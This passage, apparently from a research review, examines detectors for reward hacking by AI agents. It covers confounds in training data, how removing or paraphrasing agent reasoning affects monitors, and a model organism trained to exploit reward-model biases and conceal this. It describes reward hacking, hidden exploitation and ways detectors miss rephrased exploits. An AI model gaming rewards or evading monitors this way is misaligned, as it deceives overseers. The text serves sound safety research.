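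A language model rewrote the exploitative transcripts, so the small detector may have learned to recognise that model's style instead of the exploitation. Neither paper describes rewriting the honest transcripts, and GPT-5.4's average score for them is identical in all three conditions, which suggests that they were not changed.

The sharp fall when the messages are removed fits this explanation, but also the researchers' view that the agent's reasoning is the main evidence. They had another model paraphrase 30 exploits that the detector had caught, and the detector then missed 7, but this result fits both explanations too. To settle the question, they would need to paraphrase the honest transcripts in the same way and retrain the detector.

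Another problem is that the honest examples include 1,212 runs in which the agent was told to hack and earned no reward. Belenky and colleagues describe these agents as having refused, but an agent that tried to hack and failed would also earn nothing. Quan and colleagues, who added Terminal Wrench to RH-Detect after finishing their experiments, leave such runs out as ambiguous. Some of these runs would count as exploitation under METR's rule of labelling attempts, so the small detector may have learned to ignore failed exploits.

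Removing an agent's reasoning can make detection easier or harder, depending on the monitor. In a separate test on RH-Detect's own sources, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.779 to 0.849. Perhaps the smaller model was more easily distracted or persuaded by the reasoning. A team should therefore test a monitor on the same kind of transcript it will receive in use.

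### Exploits of a kind nobody labelled

A new source may not contain new kinds of exploit. Hardcoded answers, for example, appear in several of RH-Detect's sources, so a detector can learn to recognise them from one source and then find them in another. To test a detector on unfamiliar exploits, researchers need to hold out a whole kind of exploit from training.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on up to 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and honest work. In some runs, they trained it on one kind of misbehaviour at a time to see whether examples that are easy to produce, such as insecure code, would help it recognise subtler behaviour, such as gaming an evaluation. The model improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples. Beigi and colleagues' Auditors had the same limitation, doing little better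 than chance when trained on flattery and tested on code gaming, or the reverse.

Exploitation itself can spread more easily. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the model for others to study.

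They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. They then had the model write several responses to each prompt, counted how many biases each response exploited, and trained the model to prefer the responses that exploited the most. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which any of the five seemed relevant.

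After the second stage, the model exploited both the biases it had practised and the five held-out ones more often. It seems to have learned to look for exploitable biases in general, rather than only a list of habits. A developer who corrected a few of these habits could not assume that the others would disappear.

The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the practised biases more and the held-out ones less. They suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but unused. By imitating those examples, the model would have learned not to use it. Training on pairs of good and bad responses avoids this, because neither response in a pair uses the held-out bias.

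The model had also read about all of the held-out biases in the first stage, though it had not practiced exploiting them. In a stricter test, the researchers described a new bias in a news article and checked whether the model exploited it more when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than when it named someone else, such as a mathematician. For Llama, the difference was small and uncertain. For Anthropic's original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Neither test shows a model discovering an undocumented flaw by itself.

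These experiments measured how far exploitation spread, but they didn't test whether a detector generalizes to new biases. The language model that counted the exploited biases had a list describing each one, and no one trained a detector on labels for some of the biases and tested it on the rest. A detector that reads only the text would probably do poorly on that test, because unwanted chocolate in a recipe has nothing visibly in common with missing medical advice.

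The model's activations might be more useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, such as adding needless decimal places or urging users to vote. But they found it by inspecting the most active features and did not measure how many exploits it would catch. In the original Llama model, the feature also responded to ordinary text about chemistry and technology, so false alarms are likely.

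Researchers could use the released model to run a proper test. They would label responses for most of the biases, train detectors on those labels, and measure how many uses of the remaining biases the detectors catch at a fixed false positive rate. The honest examples would have to include responses where the same features are appropriate, such as a recipe for chocolate cake.
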